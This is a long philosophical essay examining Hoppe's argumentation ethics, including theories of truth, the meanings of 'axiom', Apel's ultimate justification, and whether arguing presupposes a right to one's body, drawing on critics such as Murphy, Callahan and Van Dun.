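Hoppe could answer that Ann has argued, because thinking is a kind of argument with oneself. Rasmussen expected this reply. He imagined a philosopher-king who controls what everyone else does with their bodies and works out alone which propositions are true. If solitary thought is argument, then the king can argue without anyone else controlling a body. Rasmussen thought that Hoppe must be assuming that argument always involves other people, and that Hoppe might defend this assumption by saying that language exists for communication. But Rasmussen thought language was primarily for thinking, because people must have something to communicate before they can communicate it.

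Some philosophers would side with Hoppe about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Donald Davidson's argument that nobody could have thoughts without sharing a world with other thinkers, whose reactions help to fix what the thoughts are about. It also reports Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, on which nobody can follow a rule except as part of a community that follows it in the same way. If they are right, Ann could not think privately unless there were other people. But the king lives among other people too, and these arguments would show only that other people exist. Supposing that Ann is debating an imaginary opponent does not help either, because an imaginary opponent has no body for anyone to own.

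### Is an undeniable claim empty?

An undeniable claim might be false, but there is also the opposite worry that a claim nobody could deny would contain no information. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, divided meaningful statements into those we can test by observation and those no observation could refute, because they only record how we use words and symbols. They put logic and mathematics in the second group. For a positivist, the more certain Hoppe's principle is, the less information it contains. "Nobody can argue with someone who is not free to disagree" might be impossible to refute only because of how we use its words, like "no bachelor is married".

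Some of Hoppe's remarks suggest that only conversations between people who respect each other's rights count as arguments. In the lecture he considers a master who debates slavery with his slave and then keeps him, and says that this would not be real argument but "at best an idle or even cruel parlor game". If we define "argument" this way, nobody can argue without respecting rights, but we can no longer assume that Hoppe's opponents argue. Ann does not respect Ben's rights in Hoppe's sense, so she has not argued with him, and has only had a long conversation in which both gave reasons. The definition makes premise 2 safe by putting premise 1 in doubt.

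Hoppe's general answer to positivists is that there is synthetic a priori knowledge. In *Economic Science and the Austrian Method* (1995) he took the positivist principle that no statement is both informative and certain, and asked what kind of statement the principle itself is. If it only records how positivists use words, other people may use them differently. If it generalises from experience, it may have exceptions, and some a priori statements may be informative. If the positivist means that it is both informative and certain, he has produced an example of the knowledge he says is impossible.

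This is a strong reply to positivism. Bardon, in *Performative Transcendental Arguments*, credits similar replies to the philosopher Germain Grisez and helps to show their limits. He distinguishes self-falsifying claims from self-stultifying ones, which nobody could be justified in affirming if they were true. One of his examples is "I never have good reason for the statements I make". This might be true of someone, but then that person would have no good reason to say it. Bardon also lists "There can be no synthetic a priori knowledge" as self-stultifying. So Grisez's reply shows that nobody has good grounds for denying such knowledge, but not that it exists, and certainly not that Hoppe's principle is an example of it.

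Stroud's own example is a better answer to the charge of emptiness. "There is some language" is undeniable, but it cannot be an empty truth about words, because it used to be false. It is informative because it reports the fact that people speak.

Hoppe also argued in the 1995 book that the a priori conditions of action are not only facts about our minds. People act with their bodies in the physical world, so whatever action requires must exist in that world. This answers Stroud's objection for bodies, since nobody can speak with lungs he only believes he has. To extend this answer to rights, Hoppe would have to show that speakers depend on a right the way they depend on their lungs.

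### Wittgenstein on grounds

Wittgenstein raised a different doubt about calling foundations true. In section 205 of *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from his last years, he suggested that if the true is what has grounds, then the ground itself is neither true nor false. The standard metre again helps to explain this. We can check whether a table is a metre long by holding a ruler against it, and we can check the ruler against the bar in Paris, but we have nothing to check the bar against. Wittgenstein said the bar is the one thing of which we can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it is not.

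Hoppe holds that people justify every claim by arguing, and he calls his principle of prior possessions "an ultimate 'given'" that anyone who argues must already accept. If "true" meant "justified by argument", the principle would be a standard, like the metre bar. Other claims about property could be true or false by comparison with it, but it would be odd to call the principle itself true.

He could escape by denying that a claim needs grounds to be true. People who have never thought about why the ground holds them up are still right that it does. But then a foundational belief can also be false, as people have found out when a floor gave way. And if the principle can be false, we need some reason to think that it isn't, beyond the fact that we have nothing deeper to check it against. Strawson, who drew on *On Certainty* in his later work, was content to say that doubts about our most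 basic beliefs are idle because nothing could dislodge those beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an idle doubt may still be correct.

### What "true" means

On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it. On the consensus theory, "true" means what ideal arguers would come to agree on. Suppose nobody counted the fish in a certain lake on the day Caesar died, and no evidence of their number survives. On the correspondence theory, there is still a true answer to how many there were. A consensus theorist must either deny this or imagine arguers so ideal that they could have counted the fish.

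Slenzok attributes the consensus theory to Hoppe, and other readers have found it in his books from the 1970s on. If we accept it, there is a route from justification to truth:

1. People can justify the libertarian ethic in argument, and they cannot justify any other.
2. Ideal arguers would agree on an ethic that people can justify, if it is the only one.
3. So ideal arguers would agree on the libertarian ethic.
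4. What ideal arguers would agree on is what "true" means.
5. So the libertarian ethic is true.

The argument depends on step 1, which claims both that the libertarian ethic can be justified and that no other ethic can. Hoppe makes both claims. If no ethic could be justified, ideal arguers would agree on none, and none would be true. The consensus theory also avoids Wittgenstein's difficulty, since ideal arguers would presumably agree on whatever they had to accept in order to argue.

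On the correspondence theory, step 4 is false, so the argument establishes only a fact about arguers. In Liberty, Friedman thought that Hoppe must be assuming that a proposition is false if believing it is inconsistent with being able to defend it by argument. Friedman rejected this assumption, using the claim that people should never argue about what people should do as a counterexample. For a consensus theorist, though, the assumption is true almost by definition, because ideal arguers could hardly agree on something that none of them could defend. Friedman and Hoppe could therefore agree about every step that Ann takes and still disagree about whether her claim is false. On the correspondence theory, Hoppe can say at most that her claim is self-stultifying in Bardon's sense.

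Hoppe said in 2016 that arguing does not make things true, and he applied this to property rights and wrongs as well as to the earth's orbit. A consensus theorist could agree, so the statement doesn't show that Hoppe holds a correspondence theory of truth, although it seems to. On a consensus theory, truth depends on what ideal arguers *would* agree on, and they would agree about the earth's orbit whether or not anybody ever discussed it. The statement rules out only the crude view that a claim becomes true when somebody wins an argument for it, which no one should have attributed to him.

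His reply in Liberty is no clearer. He wrote there that whether something is true "must be decided in the course of argumentation", which could mean decided as a jury decides whether the accused was at the scene, or as a host decides what is for dinner. The jury can be wrong in a way the host can't, because the accused either was or was not there before the trial began. If arguers decide about rights as juries do, they may all be bound to reach a mistaken verdict.

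The comparison with the earth's orbit raises a further difficulty. Astronomers can justify their view of the orbit because the earth's motion affects what they see through their telescopes. If the earth moved differently, they would see something different and argue differently, so a good argument in astronomy is a sign of the truth. But if Ben had no right to his body, he and Ann would still talk in exactly the same way, and Hoppe would find the same commitments in their talk. If rights exist independently, as Hoppe says, we need some reason to think that the commitments of arguers would match them.

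The consensus theory supplies a reason, but many people think it reverses the explanation. We expect ideal arguers to agree that the earth goes round the sun because it does, not that their agreement would make it so. The theory is more plausible for ethics, where we can't check claims by observation. Habermas later gave it up for statements of fact but kept something like it for moral norms. A defender of Hoppe could do the same, and say that a right's existence consists in ideal arguers agreeing that people should respect it.

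That would make the conclusion true in a sense that matters, because someone who learned that all ideal arguers would condemn her action would have a reason to stop. But besides showing that Ann is inconsistent, Hoppe would then have to show that ideal arguers could not agree on some other rule for property, a question that Habermas left to their discussion.

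## Does being undeniable make a claim an axiom?

Suppose that Ben does own his body, and that Hoppe has found a good argument for it. Hoppe and Rothbard also call self-ownership an axiom, and to this there is a simple objection:

1. An axiom is a claim that people accept without argument and then use to argue for other claims.
2. Rothbard and Hoppe accept self-ownership because anyone who denies it runs into a contradiction.
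3. "Anyone who denies this runs into a contradiction, so it is true" is an argument.
4. So Rothbard and Hoppe do not accept self-ownership without argument.
5. So self-ownership is one of their conclusions and not one of their axioms.

A detective who has cleared everyone except the butler may be certain that he did it, but his guilt is not one of her premises. She inferred it from footprints and train times, and she would cite them if we asked why she is certain.

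A claim can be impossible to refute without being a starting point, and vice versa. Nobody can truthfully say that no one has ever spoken, but no science starts from the fact that someone has. Anyone working on a chess problem starts from the rules of chess, but nobody thinks those rules are irrefutable, since bishops could move differently, as they did in medieval chess.

The objection depends on step 1. Philosophers and mathematicians have used "axiom" in at least four ways, and not all of them fit that step.

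### Four meanings of "axiom"

In the second chapter of his *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle held that every proof goes back to claims that have no proof themselves. He kept the word "axiom" for those that a person must grasp in order to learn anything. The plainest example is the law of non-contradiction, that nothing can both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect. The definition of the unit was for him a starting point of arithmetic but not an axiom, because someone can study fish without it.

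A proposition is self-evident, in Thomas Aquinas's sense, if people who know what its terms stand for can see that it is true without inferring it from anything else. Flood follows one of Rothbard's footnotes to a book on Aquinas by Frederick Copleston, who distinguished two kinds of self-evident proposition. In one, the predicate only repeats the subject, as in "A is A". In the other, it names something the subject must have, as in "whatever begins to exist has a cause". Rothbard wanted the action axiom to be of the second, informative kind. He also relied on John J. Toohey, a Jesuit at Georgetown University who wrote *Notes on Epistemology*. Toohey argued that proving a claim means making it evident, so there is no point in trying to prove one that is already evident.

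In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the hero defines an axiom as a claim that its opponents have to accept and use in any attempt to deny it. Rothbard's rule of 1960 is nearly the same, but Rand also required an axiom to identify the base of knowledge, so that every other statement contained it. Rothbard left this condition out, so his rule admits claims that nobody would build on, such as "somebody has spoken". Redford's *Libertarian Anarchism Is Apodictically Correct* (2011) uses Rothbard's version. It calls self-ownership an "inescapable axiom" and gives the same standing to the claims that Redford exists, that there is truth and that conscious humans act.

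In modern mathematics an axiom is an assumption of a system, and it need not be evident or even true of anything. The German mathematician David Hilbert, who published a set of axioms for geometry in 1899, wanted to know whether they were consistent and whether any followed from the rest. Apel (1975), in *El problema de la fundamentación última filosófica*, described this as a shift from asking whether the axioms are true to asking whether the system is free of contradiction.

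The objection applies to "axiom" as Aristotle, Toohey and mathematicians use the word, but not as Rand and Rothbard do. They call a claim an axiom because its opponents cannot deny it without contradiction. They can reply that step 1 uses the word in someone else's sense, and they are free to use it in their own. The problem arises when someone calls a claim an axiom because it is undeniable and then assumes it has the other properties associated with axioms, such as needing no support or being fit to build a theory on. Flood does this without noticing. He describes an axiom as something people must accept once they understand it, cannot prove, and cannot do without whenever they think. A claim could have any one of these properties without the other two.

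### An axiom that anyone can deny

Euclid's geometry contains the best-known axiom that people can deny without contradiction. His fifth postulate is easier to follow in a later wording: given a straight line and a point that is not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. For some two thousand years mathematicians found this less obvious than Euclid's other assumptions and tried to prove it from them. In 1733 an Italian Jesuit, Girolamo Saccheri, supposed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived many strange results and finally declared one of them repugnant to the nature of the straight line, but strangeness is not contradiction. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that there was no contradiction to find, using a picture that anyone can draw with a compass:

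1. Draw a circle and consider only the points inside it. Call the chords "lines", and measure distance in such a way that the edge is infinitely far from every point inside.
2. All of Euclid's other assumptions hold for these points and lines. For example, exactly one chord passes through any two points.
3. The parallel postulate fails. Through a point that is not on a given chord, we can draw many chords that never meet it inside the circle.
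4. Suppose that denying the postulate contradicted Euclid's other assumptions. Then we could repeat the reasoning for chords and would arrive at a contradiction in ordinary geometry, since circles and chords belong to it.
5. So denying the postulate leads to no contradiction unless Euclid's geometry already contains one.

Ann could deny the parallel postulate without contradicting herself, formally or performatively. It is still an axiom of Euclid's geometry, because Euclid assumes it and uses it to prove other things, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A geometer could instead assume the claim about the angles and prove the postulate from it. In this sense, a claim is an axiom only because someone chooses to start from it.

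### What logic supplies for nothing

Now take a claim whose denial is a formal contradiction, such as "if this line is straight, it is straight". A geometer has no use for it as an axiom:

1. Suppose that denying *p* leads to a contradiction by logic alone.
2. Then logic alone proves *p*, because we may suppose that *p* is false, arrive at the contradiction, and conclude that *p* is true.
3. So whatever the geometer can prove by assuming *p*, she can also prove without assuming it.
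4. So she does not need *p* among her assumptions.

Logicians sometimes take as axioms truths that can't be denied without contradiction, since logic has to start somewhere too, but no other subject gains anything by assuming them. So in mathematics, the fact that denying a claim leads to a contradiction is close to being a reason not to make it an axiom.

Libertarians have an answer to this, because the four steps apply only to formal contradictions. Slenzok, while defending Hoppe, says that slavery involves no logical contradiction, and neither would Hoppe's owning all of mankind. Logic alone therefore does not establish self-ownership, and anyone defending it needs another justification.

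The philosopher Boris Rähme's definition in *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten* makes the difference clear. In a performatively inconsistent attempt to assert something, what the speaker tries to assert is consistent by itself, but it becomes inconsistent when we add the statement that the speaker asserts it, if necessary together with a conceptual truth about asserting. One of his examples is "I never claim that anything is true". If Ann says this, the sentence "Ann never claims that anything is true" is consistent, and Ben could say it about her without difficulty. It is even consistent with "Ann asserts that she never claims that anything is true". We get a contradiction only by adding that whoever asserts something claims that it is true.

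So it does not follow from logic alone that Ann ever claims anything, and the geometer's reason for dropping an axiom no longer applies. But on Rähme's analysis, ordinary logic does show that what Ann says is false, given two other statements, that she asserts it and that asserting something involves claiming it is true. Someone who reaches the conclusion this way has deduced it from premises, so the original objection seems to apply again.

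### Refuting a denier without proving the claim

Aristotle had already met this difficulty with the law of non-contradiction. He thought that nobody could prove the law, because every proof relies on it. In *Metaphysics* IV.4 he blamed the demand for a proof on a lack of education, since proofs would go on forever if everything needed one. Yet he thought that we can refute anyone who denies the law, as long as they say something. He added that someone who says nothing is no better than a plant, and that it would be ridiculous to look for an argument against them. Eabrasu quotes this passage as the first use of the argument from performative contradiction.

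Aristotle does not ask the opponent to admit that something is the case, but only to utter a word and mean something by it:

1. The opponent says "man", and means something definite by it, both to himself and to his listener.
2. Suppose that he means "two-footed animal".
3. Then if Ben is a man, Ben is a two-footed animal, and he cannot also fail to be one in the same sense of the words.
4. So there is at least one thing that, by the opponent's own lights, cannot both be so and not be so.

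If the opponent replies that "man" also means "not a two-footed animal", and everything else besides, he no longer means anything by the word and can no longer take part in the discussion. Aristotle added that a man who says everything is both so and not so still walks round a well instead of into it, so he evidently doesn't think that falling in is equally good and not good.

Aristotle explained that refuting differs from proving in who supplies the premise. If he himself had assumed that words mean definite things, he would have been assuming what his opponent wanted him to prove. But the opponent supplies that premise by speaking. This rebuts step 3 of the objection, at least for non-contradiction. Aristotle refutes the denier by showing him that he already accepts the law, not by deriving it from something more basic. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's follower, said much the same about her axioms.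 In his view, the failure of her axioms' opponents proves that these principles are axioms but not that they are true, and even that proof relies on them.

So people can argue that a claim is an axiom without arguing for the claim, and Rothbard was not confused when he argued about the axioms he believed in. But self-ownership is not enough like non-contradiction for this reply to work. In Aristotle's refutation, the opponent supplies everything the argument needs just by meaning something by a word. When Ann argues with Ben, she supplies words, reasons and some attention to his answers, and Hoppe adds the claim that in doing so she grants Ben a right.

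Aristotle thought the law of non-contradiction was an axiom because nobody can learn anything without it, not because its opponents fail. Self-ownership doesn't seem to meet that standard, since Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature and still founded several sciences. Hoppe would say that Aristotle unknowingly accepted self-ownership every time he argued. According to Slenzok, Hoppe also thinks that nobody could deduce the libertarian principles, because any deduction would already presuppose them. Slenzok compares this with Aristotle's view of non-contradiction.

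### Regress, circle or arbitrary stop

Apel used these two features to define ultimate justification. For him, a claim is ultimately justified when nobody can deny it without contradicting himself in the act, and nobody can deduce it without already assuming it. Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, calls some commitments rationally necessary because anyone who tries to justify or doubt one of them relies on it.

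Apel was replying to Hans Albert, a German follower of Popper, who had argued in 1968 that nobody can justify anything ultimately. Albert thought that anyone who tries has three options:

1. An infinite regress. Every reason needs a further reason, so the justification never arrives at a secure basis.
2. A logical circle. At some point the justification relies on a claim that was itself waiting for support.
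3. An arbitrary stop. The person breaks off somewhere and exempts one claim from the demand for reasons.

Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Most philosophers in the tradition had chosen to stop at something they said was evident. In the passages that Apel quotes, Albert describes a claim that is certain and needs no support as "a dogma", and compares stopping there with ending a chain of causes with something that causes itself. He thought that we can always make ourselves certain by refusing to listen to criticism, but that this teaches us nothing about the world. He recommended that we give up certainty and expose all our beliefs to criticism instead.

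Apel answered that Albert's three options are the only ones if justifying a claim means deducing it from other claims. Aristotle already knew that deduction cannot justify its own starting points. Apel proposed looking instead at what critics do. They give reasons and expect them to count for anyone who understands them. Even a critic who doubts whether arguing can ever settle anything relies on argument to say so. Apel (1978), in *Transcendental Semiotics and the Paradigms of First Philosophy*, holds that reflective thought cannot avoid relying on argument, since even solitary thinking is, in Plato's phrase, a voiceless dialogue of the soul with itself.

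Albert's third option does seem to cover two different ways of stopping. A parent who ends a child's string of questions with "because it is" stops arbitrarily, but someone who stops at a claim that the questioner is using to ask the question does not. Apel is right about this, and it is the best argument for calling an undeniable claim a starting point.

But someone has to work out which claims the questioner is using, and that person can get it wrong. Apel and Hoppe both asked what arguers cannot help accepting. Hoppe concluded that they must accept private property. Apel, as Slenzok reports, concluded that they must acknowledge every human need that people can justify to one another, and he thought that equality among arguers called for some kind of socialism. At least one of them was mistaken about what he was presupposing, although each thought that nobody could deny his result. Rähme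 no longer defends his earlier view that arguments like Apel's are infallible, though he still thinks they can be good arguments.

Apel also conceded to Popper and Albert that one person's sense that a thing is evident cannot guarantee its truth, and that claims have to hold up in public discussion. This helps Albert, because "everyone who argues presupposes such and such" is itself a claim. He can ask for its justification, which again has to take one of the three options.

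Only part of Hoppe's conclusion would fit Apel's definition in any case. Hoppe deduces homesteading from what people who argue about a conflict are trying to achieve. His premises do not include a right of the first user, so the deduction is not circular and homesteading is a theorem. For self-ownership, Hoppe can say that whoever tries to deduce it is using his body and therefore presupposes the right to it. But this is circular only in a wide sense, whereas Apel's definition refers to a circle in formal logic, in which the conclusion is one of the premises.

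### Arguing for what is self-evident

Rothbard praised Hoppe in 1988 for starting from self-evident axioms, so perhaps self-evidence can make a claim an axiom even though undeniability cannot. If Toohey was right, though, the objection would apply here, since nobody needs an argument for what is already evident.

An argument that is useless to one person may still help another. Aquinas said that a proposition can be self-evident in itself without being self-evident to us. His example was "God exists". He thought anyone who knew what God is would see that this is true, but that we do not know what God is and so have to argue from things we know better.

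The American philosopher Robert Audi went further. He defined a self-evident proposition as a true one that an adequate understanding is enough to justify believing. One of his examples is "If there have never been any siblings, there have never been any first cousins." Most people have to stop and think about this. Some then see that it is true, and others want the argument, which is that first cousins are the children of siblings. Having that argument does not make the claim any less self-evident. Audi concluded that self-evident claims do not need a proof but may well have one.

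Audi seems to be right, and this rescues Rothbard from the simplest form of the objection. Step 1 should be that people *can* accept an axiom without argument. Rothbard could then hold that self-ownership is self-evident and add, for doubters, that they contradict themselves by denying it. But self-ownership would have to be self-evident independently of that argument.

Self-ownership is not obviously self-evident. John Locke, whose theory of property libertarians took over and developed, wrote that every man has a property in his own person, but also that human beings are the property of God, who made them. A reader who accepts both claims may fully understand self-ownership and still doubt that anyone's right over his own body is exclusive. This does not settle the matter, because Audi allows that people can understand a self-evident claim and fail to believe it. But defenders of self-ownership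 need to give such a reader another reason to accept it, and Hoppe meant his argument to provide one.

### The non-aggression "axiom"

Libertarians most often use the word "axiom" for the non-aggression principle, as Rothbard did fifteen years before he read Hoppe's argument in *Liberty*. In *For a New Liberty* he wrote that the libertarian creed rests on one central axiom, and a few pages later he asked, "how is this axiom arrived at?", which is a strange question about a claim that people accept without argument. He described three ways in which libertarians had supported it. Emotivists take non-aggression as their premise because they feel strongly about it, utilitarians point to the good results of liberty, and believers in natural rights appeal to human nature. Rothbard sided with the last group and rejected emotivism because the emotivists' feelings could hardly convince anyone else.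 But emotivists treat non-aggression much as a modern mathematician treats an axiom, starting from it and offering no support, so Rothbard did not want an axiom in that sense.

The philosopher Roderick Long, in his encyclopedia entry *Non-aggression Principle*, defends Rothbard's word "axiom" on more modest grounds. Some people object that the word suggests a special standing like that of the law of non-contradiction, and Long agrees that many supporters of the principle claim no such standing for it. But he points out that "axiom" can also mean a foundational assumption of one system of thought, even if the assumption has deeper support outside that system. Newton called his laws of motion axioms and derived his mechanics from them, while believing that experience supported them. Long thinks non-aggression can be an axiom of libertarian rights theory in the same way, whatever its ultimate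 justification.

This is a good defence of how Rothbard wrote in 1973, but it gives libertarians no advantage, since a socialist is equally entitled to start from "to each according to his needs" and call it an axiom. The two are then like geometers who have adopted different postulates about parallels, and the reasons for choosing between their systems have to come from outside both.

Examples in Long's entry can extend the comparison with geometry. Euclid's other assumptions don't settle how many parallels to a line pass through a given point, and the non-aggression principle doesn't settle what a victim may do in return. Among those who accepted the principle, Rothbard allowed force in proportion to the aggressor's, the legal scholar Randy Barnett allowed only as much as it takes to restrain the aggressor and obtain restitution, and Robert LeFevre allowed none. The principle also leaves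 open who owns what, as Rothbard's case of the watch showed.

The principle is not an axiom in Aristotle's sense, because people learn arithmetic without it. At best, it is like the definition of a unit, which students of one subject have to accept.

Whether the nonaggression principle is self-evident depends on what "aggression" means. If the word means a *wrongful* use of force, everyone who understands the principle will agree with it, but only in the way they agree that A is A. Libertarians and their opponents will still disagree about which uses of force are wrongful. Matt Zwolinski's essay *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016) treats this "moralized" understanding as one of the two main problems with how libertarians appeal to the principle. If "aggression" means only using force first, the principle makes a substantive claim, and people who understand it have doubts, such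 as whether someone may break into a stranger's boathouse to reach a drowning child. Long lists emergencies among the points on which the principle's supporters disagree, along with cases where someone endangers others through no fault of his own.

Opponents of the non-aggression principle also don't have to rely on it when they argue against it. Someone who calmly argues that governments may start using force for a good cause is not using force himself, so he complies with the principle while he speaks. But people often comply with rules they don't accept, as when someone obeys a "keep off the grass" sign he thinks is silly. Even Redford, who takes the strongest view of these matters, derives non-aggression from self-ownership and homesteading, which makes it a theorem rather than an axiom.

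Rothbard seems to have wanted the word "axiom" to convey strictness. He complained that utilitarians treat non-aggression as a guideline they can override when it suits them, and he wanted "an absolute and consistent yardstick". He imagined a society that believes redheads are agents of the Devil and enjoys executing the few it has. He thought a utilitarian might count up the pleasure and approve, but a believer in natural rights never would. Yet a claim can be strict without being an axiom. In Euclid's geometry, for example, the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles holds without exception.

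### Where Hoppe's argument starts

Hoppe states his starting point, the a priori of argumentation, more clearly than Rothbard states his. Slenzok thinks that Hoppe only sketches it in his own books, and that Apel's work is needed to explain why people must argue at all, and why they must do so in public with one another.

Even if Apel does explain this, the claim that people settle disputes by arguing contains nothing about rights. To get from that claim to Ben's ownership of his body, Hoppe needs the premise in step 6 that arguing requires a right to one's body, and it is fair to ask whether that premise is an axiom.

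Hoppe's claim that arguing requires rights does not pass Rothbard's rule, under which an axiom is a claim that people must use even to deny it. Suppose telephone calls cost money, and a man calls us to say that they are free. Somebody is paying for his call, so what he says is false, but he is using a telephone, not the claim that calls cost money. Similarly, suppose Hoppe is right that nobody can argue without rights. A critic who argues that arguing requires no rights would then have rights while he spoke, but he would not be using the claim that arguing requires them.

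Rähme's definition also leads to this result. A performative inconsistency arises only when the sentence the speaker tries to assert is consistent by itself. Ann's sentence is consistent, and Hoppe's premise is supposed to be the conceptual truth that makes it inconsistent for her to assert it. If the premise is a conceptual truth, a critic who denies it is making a conceptual mistake, like someone who says that a bachelor can be married. Hoppe would have to show this by explaining what "arguing" and "right" mean. If the premise is not a conceptual truth, it cannot produce the inconsistency. In both cases, the critic's act of denying the premise does not help establish it.

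Several commentators in Liberty understood the premise and immediately rejected it, which is a reason to doubt that it is self-evident. By Audi's standards they could all have missed something, but Hoppe would then have to point it out. He could also assume the premise, as a geometer assumes the parallel postulate. His conclusion would then hold for everyone who shared the assumption, but a critic could assume the opposite and work out the consequences, as Beltrami did, so the argument would fall far short of ultimate justification.

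The economist Timothy Terrell objected in 2000 that the axiom of self-ownership is arbitrary and that people have to take it on faith. In Albert's terms, the axiom is an arbitrary stop. Eabrasu answers that performative contradiction is a test for ethical axioms, and that of the many candidates only self-ownership passes. This is a good answer if the test is sound, because accepting the result of a sound test doesn't require faith. But the test gives this result only if we already accept that arguing requires a right. Without that premise, Ann can argue against self-ownership without contradicting herself. The charge of arbitrariness therefore applies to the premise instead of to self-ownership.

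Hoppe's reason for the premise was that arguers have to be independent. If that is why he accepts it, his argument starts from a claim about what it takes to judge for oneself, not from the right or from the bare fact that people argue.

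## Does arguing presuppose a right or only control of one's body?

Ben cannot argue with Ann while she holds his jaw shut. Everyone in this debate agrees that people who argue need to control their own mouths, ears and brains. Hoppe claims that they also need a right to control them. In his lecture *The Ethics of Argumentation* (2016), he wrote that each arguer "must be entitled to exclusive control or ownership of his physical body", because otherwise the two could not reach their conclusions independently. His critics ask where this entitlement comes from.

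### Having a thing and having a right to it

Mitchell Jones, a commentator in Liberty who himself believed in natural rights, put the objection most simply. "To speak you must have control of your vocal apparatus" is true, he wrote, but it is not the same as saying that you must have a right to control it. Stolen food keeps a man alive and able to argue just as well as food he has paid for. Steele gave the example of a soldier, who controls his rifle for as long as his officer lets him and may have no right to it at all. The step they reject is this:

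1. Ann can argue with Ben only if he controls his mouth, ears and brain.
2. So Ann can argue with Ben only if he has a right to control them.

Step 2 would follow if nobody could control a thing without having a right to it, but thieves do so every day.

Rasmussen thought that the word "right" obscured the difference between controlling one's body and being entitled to control it. Thomas Hobbes used the word for a power to do something, which puts no duty on anyone else. For Locke, a right is an entitlement that other people must respect. If Hoppe means a right in Hobbes's sense, arguing may well presuppose that Ben has one, but Ann does nothing wrong if she stops arguing and ties him up. If he means a right in Locke's sense, it would protect Ben, but then Hoppe has added a moral premise that does not follow from the act of speaking.

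Murphy and Callahan imagined a theist who believes that God owns all human bodies and lets people use them, as a landlord lets tenants use a flat. The theist thinks that God forbids suicide and that outsiders may use force to prevent it. He can tell all this to a libertarian atheist while treating him as God's tenant, who may use his body but doesn't own it. The theist may be wrong, but he can deny self-ownership in an argument without contradicting himself.

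Murphy and Callahan's other example is a follower of the American land reformer Henry George, who concludes that nobody can consistently deny his right to a piece of land, because everyone who debates with him allows him somewhere to stand. Hoppe would surely answer that standing on a spot during a debate does not make it yours. Murphy and Callahan think he has to accept the same answer about bodies. Danny Frederick also objected, in Reason Papers in 2013, that arguers need to recognise only that people control their bodies, not that they rightfully own them.

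Eabrasu replies that bodies differ from land, because you can stand on land that somebody has lent you, but nobody can lend you a body. He compares a firm's manager, who makes the daily decisions, with its owner, who has the final say and can dismiss the manager. Each of us has the final say on what our own body does and cannot pass it on, so the user and the owner of a body are always the same person. Even a slave owns herself in this sense, since her master can only threaten her until she moves as he wishes.

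But "owner" now means whoever in fact has final control. Eabrasu himself separates this from *legitimate* ownership, which is what libertarians say the slave has. A slaveholder can agree that only his slave can move her arms, and still insist that she ought to move them as he orders. He then accepts self-ownership in Eabrasu's factual sense and still favours slavery. Eabrasu adds that the right to self-ownership means the right to be free from coercion, but the fact that nobody else *can* move her arms does not show that nobody *may* threaten her.

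### The slave who debates with the master

Yeager tested Hoppe's premise by imagining a slave and his owner who debate mathematics, politics or slavery itself. The slave needs time to debate and perhaps to study beforehand, and an owner who enjoys the debates, or who keeps the slave as a tutor for his children, will give it to him. David Friedman imagined an ethic under which people own half their waking hours and must work for others during the rest, which leaves eight hours a day for philosophy. Murphy and Callahan cited the example of real prisoners, such as Timothy McVeigh, who tried to justify the Oklahoma City bombing in letters to the writer Gore Vidal.

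Friedman concluded that Hoppe's premise was obviously false, since no society has ever been completely libertarian and people have argued in all of them. Hoppe replied, as we have seen, that he was asking whether anyone can justify slavery, not whether slaves can talk. This is a good answer to Friedman, because on Hoppe's view the slave has a right to his body even while his master violates it. A critic who cites a debating slave as someone who argues without that right has assumed that slaves don't have it.

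The example is still a problem for Hoppe if we ask what makes the debate possible. The master leaves the slave alone for one evening, and the slave can use his voice and mind. That is enough to explain how they can argue, whether the slave has a right to his body that the master is ignoring or has no such right. So the example gives us reason to think that arguing requires some temporary freedom from interference, but no reason to think that it requires a right. This version of the objection survives Hoppe's reply because it doesn't depend on whether slavery is justified.

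Murphy and Callahan came close to this when they said that Hoppe's conclusion relies on an empirical assumption, that people must enjoy libertarian rights in order to debate successfully. Van Dun, in *Comment on R.P.Murphy’s & Gene Callahan’s Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethics*, denies that Hoppe assumes this. He says Hoppe was not talking about anybody's legal status, and that it would be absurd to think the law must recognise a man as his own owner before he can debate. That is fair to Hoppe. But if the premise isn't about how people treat one another, Hoppe has to support it some other way, and he does so by looking at what a master commits himself to when he tries to justify slavery to a slave.

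In *Argumentation Ethics and The Philosophy of Freedom*, Van Dun (2009) describes two masters. The first, like the master in Hoppe's lecture, debates slavery with his slaves and then sends them back to their cage. The second frees his slaves once he has heard the argument that slavery is unjustifiable. Van Dun says that only the second takes arguing seriously, and Van Dun is right about these two masters.

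He leaves out a third master, who believes that his slaves are captives from a just war, a case in which Locke himself allowed slavery. This master asks them to show him where he is wrong and promises not to punish anything they say. He would free them if they convinced him. He weighs their reasons honestly but badly, and keeps them enslaved. He takes arguing as seriously as the master who freed his slaves. He can consistently claim that the captives owe him their labour while relying, when he argues with them, on their being able to think and speak for themselves. His opinion is terrible, and there are good reasons to reject it. Perhaps the war was unjust, or perhaps no war could give anybody such a right. But none of these reasons depends on his having argued with his captives.

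Hoppe could say that the captives are not independent, since the master will still have power over them tomorrow and they may be careful about what they say. Murphy and Callahan expected this defence and pointed out that a worker who owns no land and lives from one pay packet to the next is also at a disadvantage in an argument with a rich employer. If arguing required that much independence, Hoppe's argument would count against wage labour as well as slavery. Van Dun sees this problem and rejects the view, which he attributes to Habermas, that arguments between rich and poor cannot be fair.

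Hoppe needs a standard of independence that a penniless employee meets but a slave and a taxpayer do not. If the standard is only that nobody threatens anyone during the conversation, a slave meets it whenever his master makes no threats while they argue. If it is that neither party has anything to fear from the other afterwards, the employee fails it too. A libertarian can distinguish the two cases by saying that the employer has a right to dismiss the worker but the master has no right to keep the slave. But this uses libertarian rights to decide which arguments count as free, when the nature of arguing was supposed to establish those rights.

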